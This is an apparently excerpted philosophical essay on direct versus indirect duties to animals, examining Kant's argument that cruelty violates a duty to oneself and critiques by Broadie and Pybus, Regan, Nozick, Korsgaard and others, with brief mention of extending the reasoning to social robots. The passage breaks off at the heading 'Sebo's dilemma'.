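# Duties to animals and robots or only concerning them: Kant, Carruthers, Darling and the evidence on cruelty

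## What it means to owe a duty to a being

Moral philosophers distinguish duties to a being from duties that only concern it. Most people agree that tormenting a dog is wrong, but they disagree about whether it wrongs the dog or someone else. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, thought that human beings owe nothing to animals and that the duty to treat them decently is really a duty to oneself. The contemporary philosopher Peter Carruthers reached a similar conclusion about animals by a different argument. In the 2010s Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, applied the same reasoning to social robots, which are machines built to interact with people as a companion or partner would. If the reasoning holds, abusing such a robot could be wrong even though it feels nothing.

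These arguments rest partly on claims about human psychology, for instance that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to one another. The kind of duty in question determines which claims matter and what sort of evidence is relevant to them.

### Direct and indirect duties

A direct duty is one that a person owes to a being, so that breaking it wrongs that being. An indirect duty concerns one being, but the person owes it to another. Svoboda's *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms* gives exact definitions. An agent has a direct duty to an entity if and only if the agent morally owes something to that entity itself. An agent has an indirect duty regarding an entity if and only if the agent's direct duty to some entity requires something that concerns the first entity.

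It follows that every indirect duty rests on a direct one. Anyone who asserts an indirect duty regarding dogs therefore has to say whom people owe it to. People can owe it to themselves. If a woman owes it to herself to develop a good character, that duty may limit what she does to animals.

Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, explains what owing adds to a duty through the case of a man who promises Stephanie that he will help her move house. If he fails to turn up, he has done something wrong, and he has also wronged Stephanie. For Jonker, the difference is that Stephanie is the proper person to receive an apology and any redress, and the one who can forgive him. Jonker thinks bystanders may also demand that the man keep his word, and that it is good that they do when the victim is too timid to speak up. Those who could complain about an act are therefore only those who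 could complain on their own account, not everyone who could object.

Another useful but imperfect sign that a duty is owed to someone is that they can waive it. Stephanie, for example, can release the man from his promise. But Jonker thinks people still owe the dead what they promised them, even though the dead can't release anyone from a promise.

### Four everyday cases

Suppose a man smashes the windshield of his neighbour's car. He wrongs the neighbour, who can complain and ask him to pay. The neighbour could also have waived the duty beforehand, say by telling the man to break up the car for scrap, and then the man would have wronged nobody.

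The same is true of defacing a painting that one person owns. DeGrazia and Millum (2021) explain in *Moral Status* that someone who destroys a beautiful painting for no reason wrongs the people with legitimate claims over it, not the painting. When the work is public, many people have such claims, and none of them can waive the duty for the rest. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974) wrote that the Taj Mahal's custodians protect it for the sake of a nation's pride and of art lovers, because a building has no good of its own that anyone could help or hurt.

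A duty may also be owed to no one in particular. Jonker finds it intelligible that people have such a duty not to cut down redwoods just for fun, because of the value of the trees. This would not be an indirect duty by Svoboda's definition, since it derives from no direct duty. A philosopher who denies that people owe anything to animals could likewise call cruelty to them wrong without saying that it wrongs anybody, though Kant and Carruthers did not do so.

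On DeGrazia and Millum's view, a corpse has no interests, so nobody can wrong it. Someone who mistreats it may still wrong the family, and perhaps the person who has died. Feinberg thought that some interests outlive their owner, including interests in one's body, property and reputation, and that a proxy can press the resulting claims. He allowed that this may be a kind of fiction, though one that living people have a real interest in preserving. On this account, the time to waive these claims is before death. Carruthers (1992), in *Contractualism and Character*, imagines an astronaut, Astrid, who will never see another person again and who idly feeds her dead grandfather's body to her cat, although he had often said that he did not care what happened to it. But Carruthers judges the act wrong. Anyone who agrees must explain why without relying on the claims of the grandfather or the family.

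Hurting a child wrongs the child. The parents have a complaint too, but their consent would not make the act permissible. Tom Regan, an American philosopher and advocate of animal rights, relied on this judgement in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1985), where he argued that someone who tortures a young child wrongs that child whether or not other people are upset.

A small child cannot waive a right or bring a formal complaint. Feinberg pointed out that children still have legal rights, which trustees and attorneys assert for them. He saw no logical reason why a proxy could not do the same for an animal. So the fact that a dog can neither complain nor release anyone from a duty does not show that people owe it nothing.

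### Moral standing

A being has moral standing, or moral status, if it counts morally for its own sake, and people can therefore owe it duties. DeGrazia and Millum give two conditions for this: moral agents have obligations about how they treat the being, and they have those obligations for its sake. A child meets both conditions, but a car meets only the first, because people's obligations about how they treat it are for the owner's sake. Animals can be in the same position as the car. Korsgaard writes in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* that a dog does not have standing if its pain matters only because it distresses the owner.

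Sentience is the capacity for conscious pleasure and pain. Many philosophers, including DeGrazia and Millum, think that a being must be sentient to have interests, and that any being with interests has moral standing.

Even if a being has no moral standing, there can be limits on what people may do to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* gives the example of an old tree in a town square, which nobody may destroy for fun because many people care about it. Similarly, someone who thinks that dogs lack standing can consistently support strict laws against cruelty to dogs. The strength of a duty also doesn't establish the standing of the being it concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* notes that it might be worse for a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's, even though the two children have the same status.

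Whether a being has moral standing affects how secure its protection is. Sebo (2005) observes in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals* that objects gain and lose indirect protection as people start or stop valuing them. If a kitten's protection depended only on the people who care about it, ripping its head off would be no worse than doing the same to a teddy bear.

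### Three grounds for an indirect duty

Philosophers who deny that animals have standing can explain the wrongness of cruelty in three main ways:

- The act damages another person's property or upsets people who care about the animal. The agent owes the duty to those people.
- The act makes the agent harder or crueller, and so more likely to mistreat people later. This is the brutalization argument.
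- The act shows that the agent has a bad character, and is wrong for that reason whether or not it harms anyone later. This is the character argument.

Writers often treat the brutalization and character arguments as one. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* interprets Kant as holding that mistreating animals exemplifies bad character or encourages it to develop, and so conflicts with a duty to perfect oneself morally. But an act can reveal a trait without producing it, so evidence for one claim may not support the other.

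### Kicking a dog

Suppose a man loses patience with his neighbour's barking dog and kicks it. Someone could think this wrong for several reasons, each of which depends on different facts.

On the direct view, the man wrongs the dog. Regan argued that if causing the neighbour pain is wrong because of the pain, nobody can rationally dismiss the dog's pain. Applying this view requires knowing that the dog can suffer, that the kick hurt it, and that the man had no sufficient reason, such as stopping it from biting someone. It also requires the moral premise that the dog's suffering counts for its own sake, which no study of the man's behaviour could confirm or refute. His other attitudes and how he treats people afterwards make no difference. DeGrazia and Millum describe someone who beats a wild bird to death where no one will ever find out, when nobody owns the bird and nobody is offended.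 They conclude that only the bird's own moral status can explain why the act is wrong.

Regan also described an account based on property and feelings, in order to reject it. On that account, the man wrongs the neighbour by upsetting her or by damaging something she owns, much as if he had smashed her windshield. Whether he wrongs her depends on who owns the dog, who learns of the kick and who minds, all of which are easy to check. But if the dog is a stray and nobody is watching, the account gives him no reason not to kick it. Carruthers concedes in his lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (2)* that a duty not to offend animal lovers could explain the wrongness only of acts that are unavoidably public.

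Feinberg also argued that the people whose feelings are at stake would themselves insist that the protection is owed to the animal, and that their feelings are hard to explain unless they believe this. Their distress would be real even if the belief were false. But if dogs are protected only for the sake of these people's feelings, then the belief behind those feelings is mistaken.

The brutalization argument depends on the prediction that kicking the dog, once or many times, will cause the man to treat people worse than he otherwise would have. Finding that men who kick dogs also hit people would not be enough to show this, because a violent temper could explain both. In that case, keeping the man away from dogs would not make people any safer. Testing the prediction would require comparing people who have been cruel to animals with otherwise similar people who have not, or following the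 same people over time. If kicking the dog instead used up anger that the man would otherwise take out on his children, the same reasoning would count in favour of the kick.

The political philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called this effect "moral spillover". (Spillover, more broadly, is a change in how someone treats humans that results from how they treat, see or regard an animal, a robot or an AI system.) If it is all right in itself to do anything to animals, Nozick asked, why should killing them brutalize a person who keeps the line between animals and people clearly in mind? Svoboda describes such a person, the "principled anthropocentrist", who has trained himself to see harm to non-humans as morally irrelevant and who tortures kittens for amusement. There seems to be no reason to expect this to make him treat people worse, and if it doesn't,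 the brutalization argument gives him no reason to stop.

Svoboda also doubts that we would have a duty to avoid cruelty to animals just because it dulled our sympathies and made it harder to treat people well. A man affected in this way can still treat people well, so "don't kick dogs" looks more like sensible advice than a moral requirement. This argument may overlook the possibility that raising a risk to others is wrong in itself. Most people think we have a duty not to drive drunk, even though many drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. If raising a risk can be wrong in itself, the size of cruelty's effect matters a great deal, not only whether there is one.

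According to the character argument, the kick is wrong because it expresses the man's callousness, which he may already have had and which the kick need not change. The argument does require that indifference to a dog's pain be linked to indifference to human pain. A survey that found both in the same people would be useful evidence even if it could not show which came first. Carruthers acknowledges that judgements of this sort "make substantial psychological assumptions" about which attitudes are connected and which can exist separately. They also depend on motive. In another of his cases, a woman who is snowed in for the winter cuts up her grandfather's decomposing body because that is the only way to get it out through a small window. He sees nothing to criticise, since she could do this and still have loved him deeply.

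Svoboda's own proposal is that knowingly causing unnecessary harm to an animal erodes the agent's virtues or develops a vice, so even the man who tortures kittens breaks a duty to himself. Svoboda presents this causal claim about character as plausible, not as a finding of psychology. His example makes the claim harder to defend, because if the man is as kind to people as he ever was, the virtue he is losing must be a kindness that extends to animals. A critic can ask why that kindness should count as a virtue if animals do not matter for their own sake.

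## Kant's argument that cruelty to animals violates a duty to oneself

Kant wrote very little about how people should treat animals. His main discussions are a passage in the notes that students took at his lectures and a few paragraphs of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In both, he condemns cruelty to animals but denies that people owe them anything. The two texts give different explanations of what the cruel person does wrong, and Kant's readers still disagree about whether his argument depends on how that person later treats other people.

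Some caution is warranted with the lecture notes because, as Camenzind (2021) points out in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, Kant never authorised them and was sceptical about students' notes in general. Scholars usually cite the set by Georg Ludwig Collins, which dates from 1784–85. Camenzind compared the notes on animals from different sets and found that they correspond very closely, so Kant probably did say roughly what they report.

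### The old dog and Hogarth's prints

In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant comments on the philosopher Alexander Baumgarten, who had written of duties to beings beneath us and above us. Kant objects that people have no direct duties to animals. He says animals are not self-conscious and exist only as a means to an end, which is man. He thinks we can ask why animals exist, but that it is meaningless to ask why man does. In his view, our apparent duties to animals are indirect duties to humanity.

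Kant calls animals analogues of humanity because some of their behavior resembles human conduct. A dog that has served its master long and faithfully, for example, has acted like a loyal servant. A servant would deserve a reward, so Kant argues that the master should keep the dog until it dies, even when it can no longer work. By doing this, the master cultivates the corresponding duty to people.

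Kant imagines a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn him a living. Kant says the man breaks no duty to the dog, "since the latter is incapable of judgment", but damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he ought to exercise because of his duties to mankind. *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), a short defence of the argument, quotes the passage in this modern translation.

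The dog in this example need not suffer, since a well-aimed shot may be painless. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, remarks that killing an old dog after a decade of service may be ungrateful rather than cruel, and that reasoning by analogy could explain why. According to *Kant on Our Duty to Animals*, someone who values loyalty in people cannot easily treat something like it in a dog as worthless. If he does, we may wonder how much he really values it in people. This is plausible for a household pet, but a farmer might put down working dogs all his life and remain a loyal friend, and Kant gives no reason to think such a man would be unusual.

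Kant then turns from ingratitude to cruelty, saying that whoever is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He illustrates this with *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, a series of engravings by the English artist William Hogarth, published in 1751. In Kant's description, a child pinches the tail of a dog or cat, a grown man runs over a child with his cart, and the series culminates in murder. Kant recommends the prints as an impressive lesson for children. *Brutalisation Argument*, from the German bioethics centre DRZE, adds that the main character, Tom Nero, grows up amid general cruelty to animals, and that anatomists crudely cut up his corpse after his execution.

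Kant did not originate the idea that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, traces it to ancient times and notes that Hogarth's prints made it very popular in the eighteenth century. The prints illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it. Even if their main character, Tom Nero, had been a real person, his brutal surroundings could explain both his cruelty to animals and the murder he commits.

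Kant told his students that butchers and doctors in England do not sit on juries because the sight of death has hardened them. He thought that kindness spreads in the same way as cruelty, and that people who watch how animals care for their young come to love them and then find it hard to be cruel in thought even to a wolf. He also said that Leibniz, after studying a tiny worm, put it back on the tree with its leaf so that he would not harm it.

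In the same passage Kant says that "we can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals". Here he treats cruelty as a sign of a person's character, whereas the Hogarth example concerns what cruelty leads to. The lectures therefore contain the beginnings of both the character argument and the brutalization argument, which Kant does not separate.

### Why only persons can put us under an obligation

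In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant gives a more general argument that nobody can have a duty to an animal:

1. To have a duty to someone is to be under a moral constraint that comes from that individual's will.
2. The one who imposes the duty must therefore be a person, which for Kant means a rational being who can act on moral laws and answer for what he does.
3. We must also know this person from experience, since the duty involves serving his ends, and we can't do that for a being we merely imagine.
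4. The only beings we know from experience who can impose obligations and have them are human beings.
5. So human beings have duties only to human beings, whether themselves or others.

Kant holds that we can have duties only to persons whom we know from experience. This rules out minerals, plants and animals, which are not persons, as well as angels and God, whom we do not know from experience. He therefore treats religion, too, as something that people owe to themselves.

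Kant's argument depends largely on the claim that a duty to someone comes from that individual's will. He thinks of morality as a system of laws that rational beings make for themselves and one another, so each is both a lawmaker and subject to the laws. A dog can't help make these laws, so it can't bind anyone through them. Feinberg suggests that a proxy could make claims on a dog's behalf, but this would not have persuaded Kant, because he thought a dog has no will of the right kind for the proxy to represent.

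Camenzind accepts that animals cannot oblige us in this way but denies that much follows from it. Kant's political philosophy recognised "passive citizens", among whom he counted women, children and apprentices. The laws protected these people even though they had no part in making them. The comparison is not exact, since women and apprentices are persons in Kant's sense whatever their political rights. But it shows that Kant needs a further argument to get from "animals cannot make moral laws" to "people may use animals as mere means". Camenzind looks for one in Kant's other works and finds that Kant mostly assumes the conclusion. Alexander Broadie and Elizabeth Pybus similarly complain in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974) that Kant merely assumes that human beings are the only rational creatures we know.

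Duties to oneself raise a problem because a person could presumably release himself from them, as a man could if he had promised only himself that he would help Stephanie move house. As Baranzke explains it, Kant answers that a human being has two aspects. As a rational being he imposes the obligation, and as a natural being who has reason he is subject to it, so his wishes cannot cancel what his reason commands. Kant also held that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, since a person can recognise an obligation to others only if his own reason puts him under it.

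Kant explains the common belief that people owe something to animals as an "amphiboly", a term he had used in the *Critique of Pure Reason* for confusing an object of pure thought with an object of experience. In the moral version, a person mistakes a duty to himself for a duty to another being. On this view, a man who feels that he owes his old horse a comfortable retirement does have a duty to provide one, but he owes it to himself rather than to the horse.

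Timmermann offers two comparisons. Someone who has agreed to look after a child may owe that duty to the parent, although the child receives the care. The second comparison, truthfulness, is closer to what Kant had in mind. A person usually needs someone else to be truthful to, but Kant thought of truthfulness mainly as a duty to oneself and held that most lies violate nobody else's rights.

### How cruelty damages the cruel person

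Kant explains in one long sentence why cruelty to animals violates a duty to oneself. People naturally share in the suffering of others, including animals. Violent and cruel treatment of animals dulls this shared feeling and gradually wears away a natural tendency that Kant calls "very serviceable to morality" in people's dealings with one another. People owe it to themselves to preserve what helps them act morally, so they have a duty to themselves not to be cruel to animals.

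Kant is better known for arguing that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, and he did not think sympathy was valuable in itself. But he thought that human beings, as animals with reason, need help from their feelings. Later in the same book he says that people have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion. They should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where the poor live to spare themselves painful feelings. Nature gave us these feelings, he writes, to bring about what the thought of duty alone would not.

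The argument requires that animals can suffer, or at least that people respond to them as if they could. Kant had no doubt that animals can suffer. Baranzke notes that he credited them with sensation and choice, and so rejected Descartes' view of them as machines. The argument also requires that people use the same capacity for sympathy with animals and with other people. If the two capacities were separate, a possibility Kant does not consider, a man could destroy his sympathy for animals and keep his sympathy for people.

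The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer found this approach revolting. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he complained that Kant would have us feel sympathy for animals only as practice for feeling it towards people. A defender of Kant could reply that this confuses the basis of the duty with what a kind person has in mind. Someone with healthy sympathy will feel for the animal itself, and Kant wants him to keep that feeling. But this reply does not answer the deeper part of Schopenhauer's objection, since Kant still cannot say that a horse's pain makes it wrong to beat the horse.

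Kant's rules were fairly demanding for their time. People may kill animals, but only quickly and without pain. They may make animals work, but not beyond the animals' strength, and Kant adds that human beings have to submit to such work themselves. He abhors agonising experiments "for the sake of mere speculation" when researchers could reach their goal without them. People should be grateful to an old horse or dog that has worked for them for years, as they would be to a member of the household, though Kant thinks even this gratitude is a duty they owe only to themselves. He is more lenient about experiments in his lectures, where he says that vivisectionists act cruelly but can justify it, because their aim is praiseworthy and animals are man's instruments, while cruelty for sport cannot be justified this way.

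Some of Kant's defenders think that these rules protect animals about as much as rival theories do. Lara Denis, who defends Kant's account in a 2000 paper, argues that he goes further than utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on the welfare of everyone affected. She points out that Kant recognised duties regarding insects. Camenzind answers that utilitarians will include insects too if science shows that insects are sentient.

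Camenzind also finds that the theories differ in practice. Regan's theory of animal rights forbids even painless slaughter, which Kant allows. On experiments, Kant asks whether the purpose is important and whether the researchers are causing more pain than they need to. A utilitarian would also ask whether the benefit to people outweighs the harm to the animals. Suppose that a painful experiment on a thousand monkeys would slightly improve a treatment for a mild illness, and that no gentler method exists. A utilitarian could forbid it because the monkeys' suffering would outweigh the benefit. Kant could not give that reason, because on his theory the monkeys' suffering has no weight of its own.

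### Crystals and plants

Just before he turns to animals in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant condemns the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature that cannot feel. His examples are crystal formations and the "indescribable beauty of plants". Someone who enjoys smashing crystals weakens his disposition to love something apart from any intention to use it, even though he harms nobody and there is no suffering for him to share. Kant says this disposition is not itself moral but "greatly promotes morality or at least prepares the way for it".

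Kant presumably thought that a person who can value a crystal without wanting anything from it will find it easier to respect people without using them, though he does not say so explicitly. This link is looser than the one for cruelty, since he says that violent treatment of animals is "far more intimately opposed" to a person's duty to himself.

In his earlier lectures, Kant had explained the duty not to spoil the beauty of nature as a duty to other people. He told his students that what one man has no use for may still be of use to another, so the agent ought to consider his neighbour and need pay no attention to the thing itself. Guyer (1991), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, quotes the passage as typical of how philosophers then thought about the subject. By 1797 Kant was instead treating the destruction of a crystal as a failure towards oneself, without reference to the neighbour.

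Indirect duties can therefore concern things that have no feelings, provided that the way a person treats them affects his character. Timmermann notes, however, that Kant's examples of lifeless things all come from nature and never include an artefact. He speculates that Kant may have thought that destroying artefacts does no psychological harm, or that the people who make them complicate the case, or that Kant may simply have liked crystals. It is unclear from Kant's text whether wrecking a manufactured object damages a person in the same way, which matters for extending the argument to robots.

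### Two readings of the argument

On the most common interpretation of Kant's argument, the predicted-effect reading, cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people more likely to violate their duties to other people. On the disposition reading, it is wrong because it damages the cruel person's own moral disposition, regardless of how he later treats other people.

The predicted-effect and disposition readings have different implications for a castaway who will never see another human being and who tortures goats to pass the time. He does nothing wrong on the predicted-effect reading, since there is nobody for him to mistreat later, but on the disposition reading he violates a duty to himself every time he does it.

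The lectures mostly support the predicted-effect reading. In them, Kant says that the cruel man becomes hard towards people, and that all duties regarding animals aim indirectly at duties to mankind. On this reading, the argument depends on facts that could have been different. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Timmermann quotes, notes that if torturing animals made people kinder to one another, Kant's argument would apparently make it a duty to torture puppies and kittens. Timmermann thinks Kant is right about how people behave, but Wood's point is that an argument against torturing puppies should not depend on whether Kant is right about this.

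Baranzke defends the disposition reading by pointing to where Kant put the passage. The part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue divides duties into those to oneself and those to others, and then into perfect and imperfect ones. A perfect duty requires or forbids a certain kind of act, while an imperfect duty requires a person to adopt a general aim, such as helping others. Kant discusses animals at the end of the book on perfect duties to oneself. Baranzke argues that if Kant had condemned cruelty mainly because it endangers other people, he should have put the passage under duties to others. Baranzke regards the sentence about dulled sympathy as a traditional argument that Kant repeats, not as his strongest one.

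Svoboda also rejects the predicted-effect reading, partly because Kant's language is too strong for it. In the lectures Kant calls tormenting animals "demeaning to ourselves", which does not sound like a warning about later effects. But Svoboda, following a suggestion of Guyer's, thinks the duty is to improve one's own moral character, which Kant classes as an imperfect duty. This fits poorly with the passage's position in the book, though it explains better than Baranzke's account why Kant talks about a feeling that wears away gradually, since a duty of self-improvement would require people to avoid gradual damage to their character.

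If the disposition reading is right, Kant's argument depends less on psychology, because it does not need the further claim that people with dulled sympathy will treat others worse. Camenzind goes further and says that the common complaint about Kant's "dubious psychological claim" applies only to the lectures. That seems too generous, because *The Metaphysics of Morals* also gives the dulling of sympathy as the reason cruelty is wrong, and whether cruelty dulls sympathy is a question of fact. A finding that cruel children grow up no more violent than anyone else would refute the predicted-effect version, but it would not affect the disposition version unless it also showed that their sympathy was undamaged.

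Kant's remark about butchers raises a problem for his argument on either reading. If years of slaughtering animals harden a butcher enough to make him unfit for a jury, then killing animals for a living dulls sympathy even when it is done quickly and painlessly, yet Kant permits such killing. He might answer that the butcher has a good reason and the man who tortures kittens has none, but a good reason does not obviously keep a person's sympathy from being dulled. Camenzind similarly concludes that if agonising experiments violate a perfect duty to oneself, researchers should not perform them even for a purpose that morality requires, although Kant thought they could.

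### Whether an indirect duty is a real duty

Kant's readers also disagree about whether indirect duties are real duties. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill calls them "real duties that bind all who are capable of having duties". Denis likewise describes duties regarding animals as "genuine, well-grounded Kantian duties". Timmermann quotes both and disagrees. He thinks indirect duties are duties only in a manner of speaking.

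Timmermann explains indirect duties with the example of a debt. If I owe you money and can repay it only by cheque, I have an indirect duty to write you a cheque. If I also have cash on me, I may use either. My duty is to repay you, and writing cheques is not morally good in itself. Kant also speaks of indirect duties to acquire wealth and to promote one's own happiness, and nobody takes these to be good in themselves. Similarly, Timmermann argues that nothing about an animal makes it morally good to treat it decently. Decent treatment is a means of looking after one's own moral health, and there would be no duty if neglecting it did that health no damage.

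On one point the dispute is partly about words. When a cheque is the only way to repay a debt, a person who refuses to write one has failed in his duty, and it would be odd to say that he has merely ignored advice. O'Neill and Denis are right to that extent. But they need to answer a problem that Timmermann's example also raises, which is that there might be more than one way to keep one's sympathy alive. If a man torments cats at weekends but restores his sympathy by nursing the sick on weekdays, he has fulfilled the duty by other means. Baranzke's reading would avoid this result, since a perfect duty forbids the act itself and does not let a person make up for it elsewhere.

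Kant's example of the cold-hearted benefactor makes it harder to see why sympathy should be obligatory. This man is temperamentally indifferent to others' suffering but helps them out of duty. Svoboda points out that he fulfils his duties of beneficence even though he has no sympathy to lose. Kant could reply that most people are not like this and would be reckless to rely on becoming so. Similarly, a recovering alcoholic who has promised to look after his children may be able to keep that promise with alcohol in the house, but he still has good reason to get rid of it.

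Some philosophers conclude that a Kantian should look for duties to animals themselves. Korsgaard (2004) revises Kant's theory in this direction in *Fellow Creatures*, but Sargentis, in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, thinks that any such revision would violate the theory's basic principles.

### Broadie and Pybus's charge of inconsistency

Broadie and Pybus think that Kant's position fails by his own account of duty. A Kantian duty is supposed to hold for rational beings as such, and the usual test is whether a person could will the principle of his action as a law for everyone. Broadie and Pybus see no contradiction in willing that everyone should treat animals as if they could not suffer, and they find no attempt by Kant to show one. Instead he relies on a claim about human psychology. They argue that even if this claim is true, it is true of human beings and not of rational beings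 as such, so it cannot support the kind of duty he had in mind.

This objection probably demands too much. Kant can say that every rational being with duties to itself must preserve its capacity to act morally, but that what this involves depends on the kind of being, much as the duty to repay a debt holds everywhere although the means of payment vary. For human beings it involves protecting their sympathy, which angels might not have, and a book about human duties can take that into account.

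The charge of inconsistency is more serious. Kant divides everything into persons and things, and he counts animals as things, which people should use as means to their ends. Yet according to Broadie and Pybus, he argues that using animals as means will lead us to use human beings as means. If so, the same should be true of using any other thing, because only rationality could set animals apart morally, and Kant says they lack it. He would then have to conclude that we should never use anything as a means, even a hammer. This conclusion is absurd and contradicts his own principle that whoever wills an end wills the means to it.

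Broadie and Pybus suspect that Kant called animals analogues of humanity because he saw the difficulty, but they do not think the analogy helps him. In the lectures he speaks of animal acts that "spring from the same principles" as human ones, yet elsewhere he holds that only rational beings can act on principles.

Regan rejected Kant's view of animals but defended him against this charge in 1976. He replied that Broadie and Pybus had confused using an animal with maltreating it. Kant never claims that people who use animals will come to use each other. He allows people to plough with oxen and eat beef. He warns against cruelty to animals, which one can oppose without opposing their use.

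This answers the charge as Broadie and Pybus stated it. Kant needs only a difference in how treating a dog or a hammer affects the person who does it, not a morally relevant difference between the two. There is an obvious difference in effect, because a dog yelps when someone hits it and a hammer does not. The analogy with humanity can also explain this difference without implying that dogs are rational. People respond to a dog's pain and loyalty as they do to each other's, so the way they treat dogs can shape their feelings.

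Broadie and Pybus published a rejoinder in 1978, and Regan's distinction leaves Kant with a problem about what "maltreating" means. In ordinary speech, to maltreat a horse is to treat it worse than it ought to be treated for its own sake. Kant cannot mean that, so he has to mean something like "treating the horse in a way that damages the person who does it". The limits on what people may do to animals would then depend on what hardens human beings, which need not be what hurts animals. Suppose a factory kept its pigs in constant pain but arranged the work so that no employee ever saw or heard them, and everyone who worked there remained as sympathetic as before. Most people would say the factory maltreats its pigs. Kant could say so only if running such a place, or choosing not to look, damages a person in some way that his remarks about dulled sympathy do not describe.

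## Whether Kant's ethics can support duties to animals themselves

Many philosophers who accept Kant's advice about animals think he gives the wrong reason for it. If a man tortures a dog, the wrong seems to lie in what happens to the dog. But Kant holds in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that the man violates a duty to himself, and that the dog's agony matters only because of what it does to his character. Michael Cholbi argues in *A direct Kantian duty to animals* that this gets the explanation backwards, and that disregarding an animal's welfare misuses our moral agency because it wrongs the animal. He makes this objection even though he thinks later research linking cruelty to animals with violence has vindicated Kant's psychology.

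Kant's reply is that such critics mistake a duty to themselves for a duty to the dog. This is convincing only if there is an independent reason to think nobody can owe a dog anything. His reason was that a dog can't help make moral laws, but several recent philosophers in the Kantian tradition deny that this rules out duties to dogs.

### Nozick's question

Other critics doubt Kant's psychological claim that mistreating animals leads people to mistreat humans. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick doubts that killing animals would brutalize someone who clearly distinguishes them from people. He wonders whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. He also argues that enjoying hitting a baseball squarely with a bat does not make him much more likely to hit someone's head, because he understands that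 people differ from baseballs, and he asks why the case of animals should be different. Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, finds Kant's claim peculiar for the same reason. She asks why we would be tempted to treat humans as we treat animals if reason really told us that animal suffering does not matter in the way human suffering does.

One reply is that people's feelings respond to what they see and hear, whatever they believe about moral standing. People wince at an injury in a film even though they know nobody is hurt. A beaten dog, unlike a baseball, cries out and tries to get away, so a man who is sure that dogs have no moral standing may still have to suppress his pity to keep beating one. That may be the same pity that would stop him from beating a person.

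This makes spillover possible but does not show that it happens. Surgeons get used to cutting into people, but nobody expects this to make them violent outside work. People can apparently confine a dulled reaction to one setting, at least when they have a good reason for what they do there. Nozick grants that the question is empirical. He says the puzzle concerns "sophisticated people" who can draw distinctions and act on them, which may exclude young children and adults in a rage. Kant's claim could therefore be true of many people, but he wanted a duty that binds everyone.

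The reply also has awkward consequences. If only visible suffering affects us, a fish that suffers in silence gets less protection than a dog that howls, and a machine that merely looked hurt might get some. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) raises the further problem that Kant's theory encourages people to exploit an analogy between humans and animals that he himself considers mistaken. He would be more consistent if he told them not to make the mistake. They could perhaps learn to stop pitying dogs, much as medical students learn not to faint at the sight of blood. Kant could say that this is too risky because people cannot dull their sympathy for dogs without dulling their sympathy for one another, but Nozick questions that very claim.

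### Korsgaard's argument

Kant's formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends by reason, so the formula seems to leave animals out. In an essay on early human history, he imagines the first man telling a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use. From then on, the man no longer regards animals as fellow creatures.

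Korsgaard thinks that Kant's own argument for the formula leads to a different conclusion. She does not claim that people can simply perceive the special value of reason, or of sentience, because Kant denied that we have this kind of insight. Instead she asks what people have to assume about themselves in order to make choices:

1. A rational being cannot choose to pursue something without taking it to be good absolutely, so that everyone has some reason to promote it.
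2. Most of the things people pursue are good only for them. Coffee, for example, is worth having only for someone who likes it.
3. When people pursue such things as if they were good absolutely, they assume that what is good for them matters because they themselves matter. In Kant's terms, they take themselves to be ends in themselves.
4. They make this assumption about themselves as creatures for whom things can be good or bad, and not only as creatures who can reason.
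5. Things can be good or bad for other animals too.
6. People should therefore treat other animals as ends in themselves.

The fourth step is the most controversial. Korsgaard defends it with the example of someone who decides to grow vegetables. The gardener then has to weed even on days when she does not feel like it, and by doing so she respects a choice she made as a rational being. But she could not have respected that choice before she made it. Her only reason for making it was that growing vegetables would be good for her. Korsgaard adds that food, sex, comfort and freedom from pain and fear are good for people because they are animals.

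Korsgaard's argument covers only beings that can like and dislike things, and be happy or suffer. This excludes cars and weeds, although things can be good or bad for them. Riding the brakes is bad for a car only because people want to use the car. Rain is good for weeds whatever anyone's purposes, but weeds have no point of view from which it is good.

Chignell (2020), in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, objects that people may treat their own goods as absolutely good because those goods are theirs. In that case, parity would require only that other animals treat their own goods in the same way, which they cannot do. "Theirs" has to mean something like "belonging to beings who can reason", because if each person counted only his own good, the argument would give nobody a reason to care about other people either.

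Korsgaard considers this restriction and replies that nothing in the argument supports it. Only rational beings have to make the assumption, but that does not mean it is only about them. She is right, but she is trying to show what a rational being must assume, so her opponent needs only a consistent alternative, even an ungenerous one.

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose their reason and can decide beforehand whether someone will torture them afterwards. She thinks nobody could sincerely say the torture would not matter. Most people would probably agree, which suggests that they value their animal selves independently of their reason. But a person might dread the torture only because it would happen to them, so the example does not fully answer Chignell.

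### Sebo's dilemma

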